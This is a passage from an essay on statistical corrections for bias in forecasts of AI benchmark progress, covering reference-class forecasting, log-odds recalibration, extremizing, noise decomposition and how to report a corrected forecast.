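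Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, worked out the adjustments for transport. His method, reference-class forecasting, has three steps. The forecaster collects similar past projects, normally at least ten, finds the distribution of their cost overruns, and then decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. For rail, half of the past projects stayed within 40% of their original budgets and 80% stayed within 57%. A £300 million metro budget therefore becomes £420 million if the client accepts an even chance of overspending, and £471 million if the client accepts only a 20% chance. (Flyvbjerg's text gives £504 million for the 20% case, but that figure matches his 68% uplift for a 10% chance.)

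In AI forecasting terms, £420 million is a best estimate corrected for bias, and £471 million is a planning assumption. Both come from the same data, and reporting both shows readers how much of the increase is correction and how much is safety margin.

Flyvbjerg's method adjusts a forecast by the full size of past overruns, while the partial formula would adjust it by only a share of them. A full adjustment is reasonable when the reference class is large and the bias is stable, and Flyvbjerg reports that optimism in transport budgets had stayed high and constant for 70 years. But organised forecasts of AI benchmarks go back only about five years, and their errors have sometimes changed direction from one year to the next.

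The choice of reference class can also reverse the direction of the correction. Company leaders have mostly set deadlines for AI products that were too early, while panels have mostly forecast benchmark scores that were too low. A forecaster correcting for these errors would move a June date for a new AI system later if they treated it as a company leader's promise, but earlier if a panel had predicted it.

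*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. Some studies found that estimators had been too pessimistic, so an uplift would have made their estimates worse. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt the method because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Choosing a reference class is also difficult, because a broad class mixes unlike projects and a narrow one contains too few. AI forecasters face the same problem, since it is hard to find even ten benchmarks similar to the one being forecast. Sponsors can also game the method by submitting a low estimate when they know an uplift will follow.

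The review also describes a 2014 modelling study in which Bordley used the reference class as a starting distribution and updated it with a forecast built from the details of the project. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either one alone. The study used simulated decisions, so the result supports partial correction in principle but does not show how well it works on real projects.

### Recalibrating yes-or-no forecasts

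For yes-or-no questions, an analyst can compare stated probabilities with how often the events happened and fit a recalibration curve. A common form has two settings, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The setting a shifts every probability in the same direction. A b above 1 corrects underconfidence by moving probabilities away from 50%, and a b below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them towards 50%. If events that a forecaster gave a 30% chance happened 45% of the time, and b is 1, then a is about 0.65 and a new forecast of 10% becomes about 17.5%.

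The curve can correct a bias towards slow progress only if "yes" always means faster progress. Otherwise, underestimating progress makes the forecast too low for "Will AI pass this test?" and too high for "Will this test remain unsolved?", and the errors cancel.

The method also assumes that the forecaster's habits will stay the same, and it needs many outcomes. An estimate of a from fifty independent questions has a standard error of about 0.28 if the probabilities are near 50%, and about 0.47 if they are near 10%. Both figures apply only when the analyst already knows b, which is rarely true. Few forecasters have fifty independent resolved questions about AI capabilities, so most will have to shrink their estimate of a towards zero and leave b at 1.

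### Pushing pooled probabilities away from 50%

Researchers who combine many people's probabilities often make the result more extreme, a practice called extremizing. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a probability of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 94% (odds of 16), and 20% becomes 6%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain part of the need for this adjustment in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. A forecaster who believes something is 98% likely has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. They note that the median isn't pulled this way. People may also hold different pieces of evidence, in which case the group knows more than any member.

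*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the argument about separate evidence with a coin whose bias nobody knows. If every bias is equally likely, someone who sees one toss land heads should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Two people who each see a different toss land heads will both say 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4. The average of their forecasts therefore has to move away from the prior, which is the probability they both started with.

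In this example the prior is 50%, but in AI forecasts it often isn't. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving a 10% chance that AI will pass a test next year, and each then finds separate evidence that raises this to 20%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 36%. Squaring the odds to push 20% away from 50% would give 6%, which is lower than the 10% they started with.

Extremizing can't correct a bias toward predicting slow progress, and it makes that bias worse when the probabilities are low. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did. Extremizing that forecast by squaring the odds would have lowered the probability to about 0.06%.

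Even pushing a combined forecast away from the right prior can make it less accurate if the forecasters hold the same evidence. LEAP shows its panellists recent data on each question, and most of them read about the same model releases, so they probably share much of what they know. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its assumptions, a small push is more likely to help than to harm, but that it doesn't always help. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that the strength of the push is another number the analyst can choose. An analyst who already knows the outcomes can pick whichever value looks best.

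### Separating bias from noise

Bias is only one reason why forecasts miss. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates it from lack of information and noise, using a game in which people predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and these changes reflect real information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also switch between 50% and 0%, but those changes are noise. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, which is bias.

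They applied this model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. They estimated that removing all noise would have cut the score by about half, while removing all bias or giving forecasters complete information would each have cut it by about a quarter. Training meant to reduce bias improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

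*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If every member of a panel underestimates the pace of AI progress, the average will underestimate it too. It therefore makes sense to average the forecasts first and then correct the average using its past errors.

The size and direction of the tournament bias shouldn't be applied to AI forecasts. Most groups of forecasters in the tournament gave too much probability to changes from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time, and the bias of a typical untrained individual would have turned an otherwise uninformed forecast of 19% into 33%. Correcting for this bias by lowering the probability of change would usually have made forecasts of AI benchmarks worse, because panels have mostly expected too little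 change on them.

Satopää and colleagues also had much more data than AI forecasters do, with 87 to 191 questions in each comparison. They assumed that the events were independent, but results on AI benchmarks are often correlated. They also assumed that forecasters didn't know about their own bias, whereas a panellist who has read about past underestimates knows about it and may already have tried to correct it.

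The components of forecast error are easier to measure when the forecaster is an AI system that can answer many questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained to forecast with different scoring rules as rewards. Models trained on the Brier score gained the most from better use of information, while those trained on the logarithmic score had the least noise. A single bias correction would therefore suit some of these models better than others, even though they started as the same model.

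### When the forecaster has already moved

Forecasters learn from their errors, so last year's bias may be gone by the time someone corrects for it. For example, after the surprise on MATH in 2022, Steinhardt's forecasts for the following year were about right.

Todd reports more accurate forecasts after late 2025, and adjusting these for earlier errors could lead to a large overcorrection. The early FrontierMath forecast was for only about half the gain that followed, but the 2026 forecast of a rise in time horizon from 1.5 to six hours seemed on track in October. That forecast assumed two doublings. A reader who doubled the expected growth because of the FrontierMath miss would have predicted four doublings, or 24 hours, while the top of Todd's own range was about nine hours.

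Todd has too few resolved forecasts to prove that the improvement will last, and the later revenue forecast may have been too high. Both are reasons not to add the full amount of an error from 2025 to a new forecast.

The AI Digest survey contains an even clearer case. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that respondents were generally more bullish after OpenAI announced o3, and the median forecast for FrontierMath rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%. The late group's median was already too high, and an analyst who added the early group's error to it would have predicted 86%.

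A forecaster who fixes a flaw in the reasoning and then adjusts for the original error counts the same mistake twice. The survey's outdated starting score for Cybench accounts for about 0.42 of the 1.03 error on that benchmark. Removing that part lowers the average error across the four benchmarks from 0.27 to 0.17, and the partial correction then turns 60% into 62% instead of 63%. The Green Book's rule of shrinking an adjustment as officials deal with specific risks prevents this double counting. Flyvbjerg is stricter and wants firm evidence before anyone reduces an adjustment, because transport budgets had long been too optimistic and showed no sign of improving.

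It makes sense to ask AI forecasters too for evidence that they have corrected their old bias, since anyone can claim to have done so. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the probability that the bias has gone. Someone who puts it at 50% should halve the correction, which again gives 62%. If the next round of forecasts is too low by as much as the last, that probability should fall.

It also helps to write down the raw forecast before looking at the record of past errors. Forecasters who look at the record first may raise the number without noticing, and then apply the formal correction as well.

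Even a successful correction for past errors can be too large. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that British projects using reference-class forecasting beat their target probability of staying within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short of theirs by 17%. Park counts this as a success for the method, and for a finance ministry it probably is, but a calibrated forecast would only meet the target. Either the British uplifts had become somewhat too large, or managers had improved at controlling costs after forecasters measured the old errors.

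### Evidence about AI or guesses about bias

Some forecasters object to any correction for bias. People who worry about AI tend to meet others who expect advanced AI soon, which could make their predicted dates too early. Most other people want to avoid looking like cranks, which could make their dates too late. Nobody knows which pressure is stronger, so a forecaster can justify a correction in either direction by choosing which one to mention. These forecasters prefer to argue directly from evidence about chips, algorithms and trends.

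This is a good objection to guessed corrections, and the formula makes no correction when no comparable forecasts have resolved, because n is then zero and so is w. That is roughly the situation for forecasts of when AI will match people at every task. Errors in one-year forecasts of benchmark scores don't measure the bias in a forecast of something decades away, so they can't justify moving its date by a fixed number of years.

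Past errors are also evidence, even when their cause is unknown. If a thermometer has read two degrees too low in fifty tests, its owner should add two degrees to the next reading even without knowing why. Knowing the cause would still help the owner judge whether the error will continue, since a faulty sensor will probably keep reading low but a cold draught may stop. A forecaster who knows why past forecasts were too low can fix the cause and no longer needs the correction. Until then, ignoring a long run of errors in the same direction discards information about how well the direct arguments work.

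The formula still requires judgement. Someone has to choose τ, decide which questions are comparable and estimate how many of them are independent. Someone who wants to forecast faster progress can make each choice in a way that favours that result. Fixing the choices before calculating the average error makes this harder, and publishing them lets readers try different ones.

### How to report a corrected forecast

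A corrected forecast should state the original number, the correction and any safety margin separately. The following example applies figures from the AI Digest survey to an imaginary benchmark.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Best score by 31 December 2027 on the benchmark's 2026 version, with at most $50 of computing per task |
| Raw forecast | Median 60%, 80% range from 39% to 78% |
| Correction | +0.14 in log-odds |
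| Basis for the correction | Four one-year benchmark forecasts for 2025, average error +0.27, scatter 0.68, counted as two independent questions, τ = 0.5. No reduction for the outdated Cybench score or for learning since 2025 |
| Final distribution | Median 63%, 80% range from 39% to 82%, no safety margin |
| Planning assumption (security team) | Prepare for a score of 77%, because being unprepared for a point of progress costs us four times as much as preparing for a point that doesn't come |

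The final range is wider than the raw one because some uncertainty about the size of the bias remains, with a variance of (1 − w)τ², or 0.12. Adding this to the variance of the ordinary scatter gives a standard deviation of √(0.68² + 0.12) = 0.76. At the bottom of the range, the extra width cancels the upward correction, so the 10th percentile stays at 39%.

The security team gets 77% by taking the 80th percentile of the final distribution, following the rule for errors with unequal consequences. A team whose errors have different consequences can take a different percentile of the same distribution. A reader who thinks forecasters have probably learned from their errors since 2025 can halve the correction.

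When the result arrives, the forecaster should score both the raw and the corrected median. If the benchmark reaches 70%, the raw median was too low by 0.44 in log-odds and the corrected one by 0.30, so the correction helped. The forecaster should add the raw error of 0.44 to the record for the next round. If the forecaster recorded 0.30 instead and then applied the new average to another raw forecast, the next correction would be too small.
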